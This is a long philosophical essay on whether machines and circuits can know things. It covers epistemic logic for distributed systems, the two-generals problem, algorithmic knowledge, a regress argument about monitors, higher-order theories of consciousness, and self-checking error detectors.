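Otto's notebook can't be part of a belief without Otto. But computer scientists who design networks define knowledge so that a component can have it without having a user or beliefs. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, admit that ascribing knowledge to a wire may seem strange, but they find it useful. Engineers often talk this way already. In an example from Halpern and Moses (1990), *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, a processor sends a packet of data and waits for an acknowledgement. Once it receives one, it knows that the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy.

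### What a state rules out

In the 1980s, the usual view in artificial intelligence was that a machine knows a fact if its memory contains a sentence stating the fact, or sentences from which it can derive the fact. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, thought this view very limited and contrasted it with an approach he called *situated automata*. In this approach, what a machine knows depends on how its states relate to the states of its surroundings over time. Its analysts use logic to describe this relation, but the machine doesn't have to contain any logic. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, argued that knowledge in this sense can obey the standard laws of the logic of knowledge even if the machine stores no formulas.

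Fagin and colleagues define this kind of knowledge precisely. A situation, in their sense, includes the state of the surroundings and the state of every component. Let [s] be the set of all possible situations in which a processor is in the same state as it is in situation s. Then

the processor knows p in s if and only if p is true in every situation in [s].

For example, suppose a rain sensor has one bit of memory and there are only four possible situations.

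| Situation | Weather | State of the sensor | Is it raining? | Does the sensor know that it is raining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy rain | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Light rain | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Drizzle | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Dry | 0 | No | No |

When the sensor is in state 1, the situation must be 1 or 2. It is raining in both, so the sensor knows that it is raining, but it doesn't know whether the rain is heavy. In a drizzle, the sensor is in state 0, as it would be in dry weather, so it doesn't know that it is raining. It does know that there is no heavy rain.

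Whatever a processor knows in this sense is true, because s is itself one of the situations in [s]. The definition is close to Dretske's condition that a signal must make a fact certain, but it doesn't require a belief, and it counts facts that were certain beforehand. It has the same weakness as Dretske's condition. Suppose we add a fifth situation, in which the weather is dry but a garden sprinkler has wetted the sensor and put it in state 1. The sensor then doesn't know that it is raining, even in a downpour, although nothing about the sensor has changed. Fagin and colleagues leave the choice of possible situations to whoever designs or analyses the system.

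### Knowing that one knows

Positive introspection is the principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. Philosophers disagree about whether it holds for people. For processors, on this definition, the proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose the processor knows p in s, and let t be any situation in [s]. The processor is in the same state in t as in s, so [t] = [s], and p is true throughout [t]. The processor therefore knows p in t.
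2. This is so for every t in [s], so the processor knows in s that it knows p.

The situations compatible with the processor's state are the same whichever of them is actual. In state 1, the rain sensor can't distinguish situation 1 from situation 2, but in both situations it knows that it is raining, so it knows that it knows. The same argument applies at every higher level.

A self-monitor would therefore add no knowledge. Suppose an engineer gives the sensor a second bit that always copies the first. The enlarged sensor is in state 11 in situations 1 and 2 and in state 00 in situations 3 and 4. These are the same two groups as before, so the sensor knows what it knew without the extra bit. The same is true of any monitor whose state depends only on the state it monitors. A monitor that could also detect the sprinkler would add knowledge, but only because it would be another sensor of the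 outside world.

This is a very thin kind of introspection, however. Suppose that in every possible situation in which Mr Truetemp thinks it is 104 degrees, it is 104 degrees. Then by this definition he knows the temperature when he has that thought, and he knows that he knows it. Lehrer's complaint was that Truetemp has no idea that his thought is correct. The proof doesn't answer this complaint, because under it Truetemp knows that he knows even if he has never considered the question.

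A similar proof shows that a processor that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. For example, the rain sensor in state 0 knows that it doesn't know that it is raining. This principle is much less plausible for people. Someone who reads the wrong time from a stopped watch doesn't know the time and doesn't know that they don't. The definition can't describe this mistake because it covers only what a state rules out, not what anyone believes. Fagin and colleagues say that a slightly different choice of which situations to consider gives a reasonable notion of belief instead.

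### Rocks and prime numbers

Nothing in the definition restricts it to processors. Wolpert objected in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that a rock on the moon could count as knowing whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on the answer. Halpern and Moses point out that even an object that is in the same state in every possible situation would know every fact that is true in all of them. Truths of arithmetic hold in every situation, so by this definition a rock knows the product of 384,384 and 20,201, which duck_master needed a calculator to work out. While mutual information couldn't account for anyone's knowledge of mathematics, this definition implies that every object knows all of it.

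The processor also knows every logical consequence of what it knows. If p is true throughout [s], and q is true whenever p is, then q is true throughout [s]. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. In Wolpert's example, someone multiplies two huge primes and tells an agent the product. The product has only one pair of prime factors, so the agent must already know what they are, even without a computer to find them. Likewise, a processor that stores 10,403, the product of two primes, knows that the primes are 101 and 103.

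This definition of knowledge leads to strange results in cryptography. Many codes are secure because breaking them would require finding the prime factors of a number with hundreds of digits, which takes far too long. Yet an encrypted message and the public method of encrypting it are usually enough to fix the original message. So by this definition, an eavesdropper who intercepts the encrypted message knows the original.

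### Requiring a procedure

Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, proposed to repair this by requiring the processor to have a procedure that computes the answer. They divide a processor's state into an algorithm A and some data d. When someone asks whether the processor knows p, the algorithm examines the data and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". The processor has *algorithmic knowledge* of p if and only if

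A(p, d) = "Yes".

An output of "No" means the processor doesn't know p, which is different from knowing that p is false. An output of "?" means the algorithm can't determine whether the processor knows p.

The algorithm has to be part of the processor's state because requiring only that a suitable algorithm exist would make the test too easy. One trivial algorithm always outputs "Yes" and another always outputs "No". For any question about what the processor knows, one of them must be right, but having both available doesn't help a processor that can't determine which to run.

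Suppose the processor's data include the number 10,403 and the information that it is the product of two primes. Its algorithm tries every divisor up to 100 and then stops. When asked whether the smaller prime ends in a 1, it finds no divisor and outputs "?". The processor knows the answer in the original sense but has no algorithmic knowledge of it. If an engineer raises the limit to 101, the algorithm finds the answer from the same data. Counting bits did not capture this difference in the case of the detective.

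An algorithm can also output "Yes" when p is false, so algorithmic knowledge is only a kind of belief until we restrict the algorithm. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm *sound* if it outputs "Yes" only when the processor knows p in the original sense, and "No" only when it doesn't. Soundness alone is a low standard, since an algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound. An algorithm is *complete* if it never outputs "?". If an algorithm is both sound and complete, the processor has algorithmic knowledge of p exactly when it knows p in the original sense.

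Positive introspection is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the rain sensor's algorithm answers questions about the weather and outputs "?" for everything else. In state 1, it outputs "Yes" when asked whether it is raining, but "?" when asked whether the sensor knows that it is raining. So the sensor has algorithmic knowledge that it is raining, but no algorithmic knowledge that it knows this. It still knows, in the original sense, that it has algorithmic knowledge of the rain, because its algorithm and data are both part of its state.

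An engineer could fix this with one extra rule: when asked whether the sensor knows p, run the algorithm on p and output "Yes" if the result is "Yes". If the rule can apply to its own results, it can handle questions about any number of levels, though each level takes another step. This rule is a sort of self-monitor, and it adds the ability to answer a new kind of question. But the sensor didn't need it to answer the question about rain.

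The repair makes algorithmic knowledge depend heavily on the details of the algorithm. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, suggests that many questions about what someone knows are really about whether they have an algorithm that can answer a large set of questions in a reasonable time. He doubts that this alone solves the problem of omniscience. If we accept all the consequences of plausible principles, such as that anyone who can compute f(x) and g(x) efficiently can also compute f(x) + g(x) efficiently, we may end up describing a being that can compute anything efficiently. Halpern and colleagues avoid this by requiring no such principles, but they concede that algorithmic knowledge then has no interesting properties of its own.

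The repair also allows a programmer to type in the correct answers. A table of such answers can be sound, and its owner would be in much the same position as Floridi's Scribe with his scroll. So whether a sound algorithm is enough for knowledge again depends on whether Floridi or the reliabilists are right.

### Two generals

A single processor that knows a fact automatically knows that it knows it, and so on at every level. Knowing what another processor knows is not automatic. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first distributed systems problem to be proved unsolvable.

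Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, his army will lose. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him on any trip. Halpern and Moses ask how long it will take the generals to agree on an attack if every message happens to get through.

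General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". When it arrives, B knows the plan. But A would be in the same state if the enemy had captured the messenger, so A doesn't know that B knows, and won't attack.

General B sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows. But B can't tell whether it arrived, and realises A won't attack without it, so B won't attack either.

General A then acknowledges the acknowledgement. When this third message arrives, B knows that A knows that B knows. But A can't tell whether it has arrived, so A doesn't know that B knows this.

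If the generals stop there, and each writes again only after receiving a reply, there are four possible situations.

| Messages that arrive | What A can't rule out | What B can't rule out | What the latest message adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 arrived | – | – |
| 1 | 0 arrived | 2 arrived | B knows the plan |
| 2 | 3 arrived | 1 arrived | A knows that B knows |
| 3 | 2 arrived | – | B knows that A knows that B knows |

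Suppose all three messages arrive. A can't rule out that only two did. If only two had, B couldn't have ruled out that only one did, and if only one had, A couldn't have ruled out that none did. This series of doubts connects complete success to a situation in which B has never heard of the plan. Another acknowledgement would add a step to the series without breaking it.

If we start from a situation and repeatedly move to one that a single processor can't distinguish from the last, we stay within the same group. With two processors, A's groups overlap with B's, so we can move from one of A's groups into one of B's, and from there into another of A's.

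A group has *common knowledge* of a fact if everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Equivalently, the fact must be true in every situation we can reach in a finite number of steps, where each step goes from one situation to another that someone in the group can't rule out when in the first. Halpern and Moses proved that if a plan guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, they must have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. They also proved that when any message can go astray, the generals can gain common knowledge only of facts that would have become common knowledge even if no messages had arrived. A shared clock can still make it common knowledge that it is five o'clock. But if the generals never attack without hearing from each other, they never attack under any plan that guarantees they attack together or not at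 all.

We can also prove directly that no number of messages is enough. Suppose that some plan works with four. The general who sends the fourth attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the plan guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other must attack even if the fourth message is lost. Three messages would therefore have been enough. The same reasoning reduces three to two, two to one, and one to none, but if no message arrives, B has no reason to attack. This regress is vicious in the same way as the line of people who borrow sugar, because the sender of each message can be sure it arrived only if another one comes back.

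Two processors may fail to reach common knowledge of a message even when its delivery is guaranteed. Halpern and Moses imagine two processors, R2 and D2, and a message that reaches D2 either immediately or after a fixed delay. If the delay is a thousandth of a second, each level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another thousandth of a second. After one second the processors have reached a thousand levels, but they will never have common knowledge that R2 sent the message, because the delay is uncertain. If every message took exactly a thousandth of a second, and this were common knowledge, they would have common knowledge that R2 sent the message as soon as it arrived.

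Real computers routinely coordinate despite these results, because they rarely need a guarantee that two things will happen at exactly the same moment. Suppose General A sends ten messengers, each with an independent 90% chance of getting through, and attacks whatever happens, while B attacks if at least one of them arrives. The chance that A attacks alone is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Most generals would accept that risk, although the plan doesn't solve the original problem.

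### What designers want from the definition

The papers containing these results present the definition mainly as a tool. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) describes this kind of knowledge as external, meaning that a designer uses it to reason about a system, but a component can't use it to answer questions. Halpern and Moses think there is no single correct definition of what it means for a processor to know a fact, and that different definitions suit different applications.

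This notion of knowledge works well as a tool. Fagin and colleagues consider a sender that must get one bit to a receiver over a line that may lose messages. The sender repeats the bit until it knows that the receiver knows it, which happens when an acknowledgement arrives. If the sender stopped earlier, the receiver might never get the bit. The receiver never learns whether its acknowledgement arrived, so it keeps sending acknowledgements. A designer who reasons this way can see what each component must know before it can safely act, without listing everything that might go wrong on the line.

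Even designers don't always use "know" in this sense. Suppose a third computer sends the sender a message that it could have sent only if the receiver already had the bit. By the original definition, the sender now knows that the receiver has it. But as Halpern and colleagues observe, the sender will usually keep sending until the acknowledgement comes, because its program checks for nothing else. A designer who says the sender stops once it knows probably means algorithmic knowledge.

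The definition doesn't settle whether a circuit knows anything in the sense that philosophers dispute. The proofs would still work if we replaced "the processor knows p" with "the processor is in a state that occurs only when p is true", so someone who thinks that wires know nothing could accept all of them. But the proof of positive introspection is a problem for anyone who thinks that a circuit lacks knowledge only because it doesn't know that it knows. If knowing depends only on what a state rules out, a circuit that knows p also knows that it knows p, even without a monitor. Anyone who thinks a monitor is needed must therefore mean something more demanding by "knows", such as being able to answer questions, and must then explain why a circuit that can answer questions about rain must also be able to answer questions about itself.

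## A circuit watched by a second circuit

Suppose an engineer adds a second circuit to Resch's pixel program. The original circuit, or *detector*, enters state X when the red value is above 128. The new circuit, or *monitor*, switches on when the detector is in state X and stays off otherwise. The monitor registers the detector's state, and someone might have said that without this the detector didn't know the pixel was red. But the monitor's state depends on the detector in the same way that the detector's state depends on the pixel, so it is hard to see why one should be knowledge if the other isn't.

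### The monitoring regress

This worry becomes an argument with five premises:

1. A circuit's state isn't knowledge merely because it reliably carries information.
2. To turn that state into knowledge, a second component must monitor it.
3. The monitor can do this only if it knows what state the circuit is in.
4. The monitor is a circuit too, and all its state does is reliably carry information about the circuit it monitors.
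5. No system has an endless supply of monitors.

The monitor doesn't yet know what state the detector is in (premises 1 and 4). It needs a monitor of its own (premise 2), which must know what state the first monitor is in (premise 3), and so on. The series stops somewhere (premise 5). The last monitor has nothing to monitor it, so it knows nothing, and neither does the one before it, and so on back to the detector. If brains consist of circuits, people know nothing either. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

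Under premise 3, no monitor can do its work until another has done the same work. This makes the regress vicious, just as it is in the case of the endless line of people who borrow sugar.

Extra monitors don't provide more information about the pixel, so if they contribute to knowledge, they must do so in some other way. Imperfect monitors lose information, as repeated copying does in Dretske's example. Suppose half of all pixels pass the test, and the detector and each monitor read their inputs correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The information about the pixel falls from 0.71 bits in the detector to 0.55 in the monitor and 0.43 in the monitor's monitor.

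Reliabilists can reject premise 1. On their view, if the detector doesn't know that the pixel is red, that is because it has no belief, not because it has no monitor. Sellars kept a demand like premise 2 and stopped his own regress by letting Jones rely on memories that hadn't been knowledge when he acquired them. This only works for someone with memories and concepts. Those who think that Mr Truetemp doesn't know the temperature will want to keep premise 1 and look for a fault elsewhere.

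### Ryle and the viewer in the head

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, used an argument of the same form against what he called the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, to act intelligently is to consider a suitable rule and then act on it. A chef, for example, would silently recite the recipe and then cook. But people can also consider rules intelligently or stupidly. A man about to swim out to someone who is drowning might think of a recipe instead of something relevant. If thinking of something relevant is intelligent, the legend implies that he must first think intelligently about what to think about, which requires still earlier thinking, and so on without end, so he could never start the rescue. Even the right rule wouldn't be enough, because he would also need the sense to apply it, just as a soldier needs more than agreement with Clausewitz's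 principles of strategy to become a shrewd general.

In both arguments, a thing can have a certain status only by getting it from something else that already has it. A defender of the legend could reply that the right rule sometimes comes to mind automatically, without intelligence. Ryle's argument doesn't exclude this, but the defender would then be conceding that intelligence doesn't always come from an earlier intelligent act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Jerry Fodor took these arguments seriously. He found it hard to think of an area of cognitive psychology to which they wouldn't apply, and admitted that he was "in trouble" if it was a mistake to answer Ryle's questions by describing mechanisms.

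People make a related mistake when they explain vision by saying that light forms an image on the retina and something in the brain then looks at the image. This inner viewer, or *homunculus* (Latin for "little man"), would itself have to see. If it sees because a smaller viewer in its own head looks at a smaller image, the explanation never ends. The monitor is a homunculus if its job is to understand what the detector's state means.

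A regress in a later chapter of *The Concept of Mind* resembles the two circuits even more closely. If nobody can have a mental process without being conscious of it, then someone who makes an inference is conscious of making it, conscious of being conscious of making it, and so on, with infinitely many "onion-skins" of consciousness around every mental process. The regress ends only if the outermost layer isn't conscious. Ryle considered an unconscious layer fatal to the view of philosophers who define the mental as whatever is conscious. Most philosophers have given up that definition since Freud, so they can accept such a layer.

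Ryle's own account of how people know what they are doing has no layers of monitoring. Someone who is whistling usually knows it, but doesn't have to keep thinking about it. Ryle compared this to a gardener who spends the afternoon expecting rain. The gardener doesn't keep predicting it, but he leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and isn't surprised when the rain comes. Similarly, people who know what they are doing are ready for the next step and could say what they were doing if asked. Ryle didn't think that doing the right thing reliably was enough for intelligence, since a clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks perfectly. He thought an intelligent performer must also be ready to detect and correct mistakes.

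### Lucas's machine with a new part

In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that machines face a regress of this kind but minds don't. He relied mainly on a theorem that Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier. For any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a sentence that amounts to the claim that those rules can't prove it. If the rules could prove the sentence, it would be false, and they would have proved a falsehood about arithmetic. So they can't prove it, which means the sentence is true. Lucas held that a person can see that the sentence is true although a machine that follows the rules can't prove it, and he concluded that the person isn't that machine.

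The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* considers the natural response of adding the sentence the machine cannot prove to those it can. This produces a new machine, and Lucas can find another sentence that the new machine cannot prove.

Lucas concluded more generally that a machine can "consider" its own performance only in a manner of speaking, because taking the result into account makes it a different machine, the old one with a new part. He thought a conscious being can reflect on itself without an extra part, because it isn't really divisible into parts. If it knows something, it knows that it knows it, and so on for as long as anyone cares to ask. He didn't regard this series as vicious, because the questions become pointless before the answers run out. In effect, he denied premise 4 for minds by holding that whatever reflects on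 a person's thoughts isn't another circuit.

His claim about new parts is wrong, however, because a program can contain and consult its own description. This may seem impossible, since a complete description would have to include a copy of itself, which would have to include another copy. But a program can use one piece of text both as instructions and as something to copy. The same trick works in English:

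Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick is general. If a program can compute something from the description of any given program, then some program can compute the same thing from its own description. So the pixel program could look up its own rule and report that it enters state X when the red value is above 128. The description includes the code that reads it, so the program can examine every part of itself. Doing so changes the contents of its memory but doesn't make it a different program.

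A program can get into a regress if it tries to predict its own output by running a complete copy of itself, since the copy must run another copy and none of them ever finishes. Gödel's limit still applies too, but people have similar limits. In a 1962 reply to Lucas, C. H. Whiteley proposed a sentence meaning roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody concludes from this that Lucas has no mind.

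The example shows that self-description doesn't need a second component, but not that self-description is self-knowledge. The instruction to write out the words twice contains everything needed to reproduce itself without knowing anything.

### Observers that need no intelligence

Daniel Dennett and William Lycan accepted observers inside the head, or homunculi, but denied that they need the abilities of the whole person. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, compares the bad kind of homunculus to the "dormative virtue" that supposedly explains why a sleeping potion works in Molière's joke. Saying that someone remembers because a little man in their head retrieves the memory is just as empty. Fred Attneave, Fodor and Dennett concluded that homunculi are acceptable if each one can do less than the person it helps to explain.

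In a machine that answers the question "Is the pixel red?", one component might recognise the question, another fetch the detector's state, and a third select the word "yes" or "no". The fetching component consists of one device that finds the right memory cell and another that copies a single bit. The copying device consists of a few transistors, each of which passes or blocks current depending on a voltage. No transistor understands the question or knows what a pixel is. The breakdown ends after a few steps because the parts at each step do simpler jobs than the parts before. In the monitoring regress, by contrast, each new monitor must do what the previous one couldn't do without help. Dennett and Lycan therefore reject premise 3. A person can know something because of how their parts work together, even if none of the parts knows anything.

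In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami argues that neither Attneave nor Dennett gets rid of the homunculus. In his view, neuroscientists play its role when they treat trains of nerve impulses as signals from which something in the brain infers what is going on. This resembles Searle's complaint that someone must still count a switch's positions as 0 and 1. This complaint is a good one about a machine whose lights mean something only to the engineer who looks at them, but it is weaker when one component's output drives another, because a transistor doesn't have to interpret a voltage to let current through.

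Maxwell Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, have a different objection. Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that they think it makes sense to attribute psychological states to a whole animal but not to its parts, so a woman sees but her brain doesn't. *The Concept of Mind* makes a similar point, that the person, not the mind, knows things. If this is right, Dennett was wrong to describe parts of the brain as having even simple psychological states. But premise 3 is then doubtful too, because people would know things even though no monitor in their heads could.

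Dennett later changed his mind about the simplest parts. In Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), he described neurons as competent agents that struggle with one another for influence, though he still denied that they were conscious in any rich sense. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) suggest that his later revision of the theory may have larger consequences than he recognised. The revision probably matters little for the regress, because a neuron that competes for influence is much more complicated than a transistor but still doesn't need to know what colour anything is.

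If knowledge can arise from parts that know nothing, it is unclear why one of those parts has to be a monitor. A detector connected to a mechanical arm is also a system whose parts work together. Explaining knowledge this way therefore removes an objection to saying that a monitored system knows, but gives no reason to think that an unmonitored one doesn't.

### Rosenthal's unconscious thoughts

David Rosenthal's way of stopping a regress belongs to a theory of consciousness, not of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* begins the case for such theories with perceptions that seem to be unconscious. A daydreaming driver may realise that he has no idea what he has just driven past, though he must have seen the road to avoid crashing. People with *blindsight* have damage to the visual cortex that seems to leave them blind in part of their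 visual field, yet they can reach for objects there with about 80% or more of normal accuracy, without being aware of seeing them.

These perceptions seem to differ from conscious ones in that the person isn't aware of having them. On Rosenthal's theory, a mental state is conscious if it causes the person to think, without conscious inference, that they are in that state. This thought becomes conscious only if the person has a further thought about it, as happens in introspection. Usually they don't, so the series ends with an unconscious thought. Ryle thought his opponents couldn't accept this option.

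Alvin Goldman objected to this kind of theory by pointing out that a rock doesn't become conscious when someone thinks about it, so why should a perception? Lycan answered that only mental states can be conscious, and that a perception is a mental state while a rock isn't. This is true, but it doesn't explain what the thought does to the perception. Rocco Gennaro, like Robert Van Gulick, goes further. He holds that a conscious state is a complex that contains both the perception and the thought about it, and that a rock can't be part of such a complex. That explains why the rock is different, but he still has to say why joining two unconscious states should make a conscious one. He suggests that the thought applies concepts to sensory information, and that conscious experience requires this.

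Goldman's objection also applies to circuits. An engineer with a voltmeter may know what state the detector is in, but this doesn't give the detector knowledge of the pixel. A defender of monitors could answer, like Gennaro, that the monitor must belong to the same system as the detector. But it would be strange if the engineer could give the detector knowledge by bolting the voltmeter to its box. The monitor and the detector would have to affect one another in a way that made a difference to the system.

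### What carries over to knowledge

Rosenthal's way of stopping the series carries over to knowledge. If an unconscious thought can make a perception conscious, then perhaps a monitor that knows nothing can turn the detector's state into knowledge, so premise 3 isn't obviously true. But the reason for wanting a monitor carries over much less well. Many people find it close to a contradiction that someone could have a conscious pain and be unaware of having it. It is less odd to know something without being aware of knowing it, as Radford thought Albert did in the quiz.

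People can also know something without thinking about it at the time. Dennett observed that people know wild zebras don't wear overcoats, even if they have never considered it, because they would agree at once if someone mentioned it. Carruthers once proposed a theory on which a state only has to be available to cause a thought about itself to be conscious. Rosenthal objected that being disposed to have a thought about something doesn't make anyone aware of it. This objection has some force when applied to consciousness but little when applied to knowledge, because the zebra example is an ordinary case of knowing. So even if knowledge required some relation to higher-order thoughts, being able to have them might be enough.

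A more important difference is that knowledge requires truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some dental patients have reported pain during drilling although the relevant nerves were dead. Fear, noise and vibration apparently made them think they were in pain. Rosenthal accepts that such a thought is enough for a conscious experience of pain, even if there is no underlying pain. Critics reply that the patients may have vividly imagined the pain, or that expecting pain may have produced a real one. Whoever is right about pain, a mistaken thought is not enough for knowledge. If the monitor switches on when the detector is not in state X, the system is in error, and further monitoring cannot produce knowledge that the pixel is red if it is blue.

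Lycan eventually abandoned the idea that a monitor must represent the state it monitors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* sets out his earlier argument. A conscious state is one that its subject is aware of, to be aware of something is to represent it, and so the subject must have a second state that represents the first. In 2014, he and Wesley Sauret rejected the second premise. They now thought that attention makes people aware of their mental states by selecting those states, not by representing them. They cited Jesse Prinz's view that attention connects a perception with working memory, where it is available for other tasks. A switch can make such a connection without carrying a description of what it connects. Gennaro doubts that awareness without representation is any easier to understand.

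### States that represent themselves

A separate monitor can misrepresent the detector's state. If someone's perception registers red but their thought is about an experience of green, higher-order theorists have to say what the person experiences. If the person experiences red, the thought seems to play no part in what the experience is like, but if they experience green, the perception seems irrelevant. Rosenthal holds that the thought determines what the experience is like. Gennaro thinks that a complete mismatch would produce no conscious experience at all.

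Some philosophers explain consciousness without a second state. Drawing on the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, they hold that a conscious state represents itself as well as something else. A conscious desire for a beer would represent both the beer and the desire. In some versions, such as Uriah Kriegel's, the state has two parts, one of which represents the other, so the first could still misrepresent the second. Vincent Picciuto proposed that the higher-order part works like quotation marks around the perception. Someone who holds up a paint sample and says that the wall looks like this can't misname the colour, because they haven't named it.

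Applied to knowledge, this approach rejects premise 2, because the detector's state could do the monitor's job itself. But it is not obvious how state X could represent itself. It carries perfect information about itself, but so does every state of a rock. Carruthers answered, in the theory he later gave up, that what a state represents depends partly on the systems that use it. His evidence included devices that turn a video camera's output into patterns of touch on a blind person's back or tongue. At first, wearers feel only tickling. After controlling the camera themselves for some time, they perceive objects in space, such as a ball coming towards them, though the device still delivers only patterns of touch.

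In the same way, state X might represent a red pixel because it triggers an arm that picks tomatoes, and also represent the program's own condition because another routine uses it to answer questions about what the program has detected. X then represents itself without a monitor, but only because other components use it. It is also unclear why representing itself would help make X knowledge. If correctly representing the pixel isn't enough for knowledge of it, the same seems true of correctly representing X.

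### Kornblith and Sosa on reflection

People can also examine their own beliefs deliberately, and many philosophers have thought that such reflection gives human knowledge something that a thermometer's readings lack. Hilary Kornblith argued in *On Reflection* (2012) that they expect too much of it. They worry that an unreflective belief may come from an unreliable process, such as wishful thinking, without its owner realising, so they want the owner to reflect on whether the belief is a good one. But reflection is another psychological process, and it may be unreliable as well. If the mere possibility of error disqualifies the original belief, it also disqualifies the result of reflection, and a third level would be no safer. If what matters is whether a process is in fact reliable, then some unreflective beliefs already meet the standard.

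Kornblith also thought that psychologists had shown reflection to be less reliable than it feels. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that they had asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have influenced them. A shopper who reflected on whether she had chosen well would probably have become more confident in a choice that had nothing to do with quality.

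Suppose a woman has 1,000 beliefs, of which 900 are true, and keeps only those she endorses on reflection. If she endorses 95% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones, she keeps 855 true beliefs and 95 false ones, so 90% of her beliefs are still true. If she endorses the same 855 true beliefs but only 20 false ones, nearly 98% of those she keeps are true. Reflection can therefore be very useful, but only if it can distinguish true beliefs from false ones. The same applies to taking a second look at the stockings.

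Ernest Sosa probably gave the best defence of reflection, partly because he didn't claim that all knowledge requires it. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compared beliefs to an archer's shots. A shot is *apt* if it hits the target because of the archer's skill, and a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. He called apt belief *animal knowledge*. *Reflective knowledge* also requires an apt belief that the original belief is apt. If K stands for animal knowledge and K⁺ for reflective knowledge, then

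K⁺p if and only if KKp.

This formula needs only two levels, because knowing that one knows can itself be animal knowledge. So Sosa rejects premise 1, at least for beliefs, and uses the second level to explain a better grade of knowledge.

Sosa used the example of an eye test in *Judgment and Agency* (2015) to explain why it is better. As the letters get smaller, the patient becomes less confident, and at some line he thinks he is only guessing. Yet year after year he gets every letter on that line right. His ability is reliable, but he can't make much use of it because he can't tell which lines he reads reliably. He wouldn't bet on his answers, and he would be foolish to. For Sosa, the best kind of knower judges only when competent to do so, as a good hunter knows which shots to take.

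Kornblith's reply is that such benefits don't depend on having beliefs about beliefs. A hunter who waits because the light is poor is thinking about the light, and a hawk could learn to do the same. This answers Sosa when the danger of error comes from the surroundings, but it works less well when the danger comes from the believer. The patient needs to find out how good his eyesight is, and he can't learn this from the letters unless someone tells him which answers were right. Even here, the benefit is a better idea of when to trust his answers. If he learned how reliable he was but ignored it, he would have one more true belief, but he wouldn't read the chart any better or make better use of what he read.

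### Watching or using

The pixel program can help separate the two. Suppose it controls the tomato-picking arm, and that shadows make red values between 118 and 138 unreliable. In the *recording version*, a monitor records when the value is in this range, but nothing uses the record. In the *correcting version*, the same monitor makes the camera take a second picture with a flash. The *built-in version* has no monitor, and the detector's own program triggers the second picture.

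Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 readings are in the unreliable range. The detector gets 60 of these right, along with all of the other 900, so the recording version is right 960 times, the same as it would be without a monitor. If the flash raises the 60 to 90, the correcting version is right 990 times, and so is the built-in version, which has no separate monitor.

Of the replies to the regress, only Rosenthal's gives a decisive role to the mere occurrence of a higher-order state, and that reply is meant to explain why a state is conscious. Ryle's readiness to correct mistakes and Sosa's judgement about when to shoot depend on what people do with their self-awareness. Dennett and Lycan's decomposition depends on what each component passes to the next. This doesn't prove that the correcting version knows which tomatoes are ripe. Someone who agrees with Sellars will say that it still has no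 concept of ripeness and can't give reasons. But they should say the same about the recording version, so they can't think that a monitor is what was missing.

A separate monitor still has a practical advantage over the built-in check. If the detector's program freezes with a red value of 200, its own check never runs, and the arm keeps grabbing leaves. A monitor with its own power supply could detect that the value hasn't changed for a minute and stop the arm. It would need a clock and a connection to the arm, but it wouldn't have to know that it is watching.

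## Two devices that check each other

A monitor with its own power supply can stop a tomato-picking arm when the detector freezes, but the monitor can break too. If its output gets stuck at "all clear", it looks just like a monitor that has found nothing wrong. In *Self-checking error checker for parity coded data* (1971), a patent filed for IBM in 1968, Carter and Schneider noted that most error checkers couldn't be checked while the computer was running. Once a checker failed in this way, errors went unnoticed until another part of the system detected them.

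Carter and Schneider designed a checker whose own faults would show up during ordinary work, rather than adding a second checker to watch the first, which is how the monitoring regress begins.

### A checker that tests itself

Their method relies on coding data so that only some patterns are valid. In an odd-parity code, for example, the sender adds one bit to each message, chosen so that the total number of 1s is odd. If one bit changes on the way, the total becomes even and the message is invalid.

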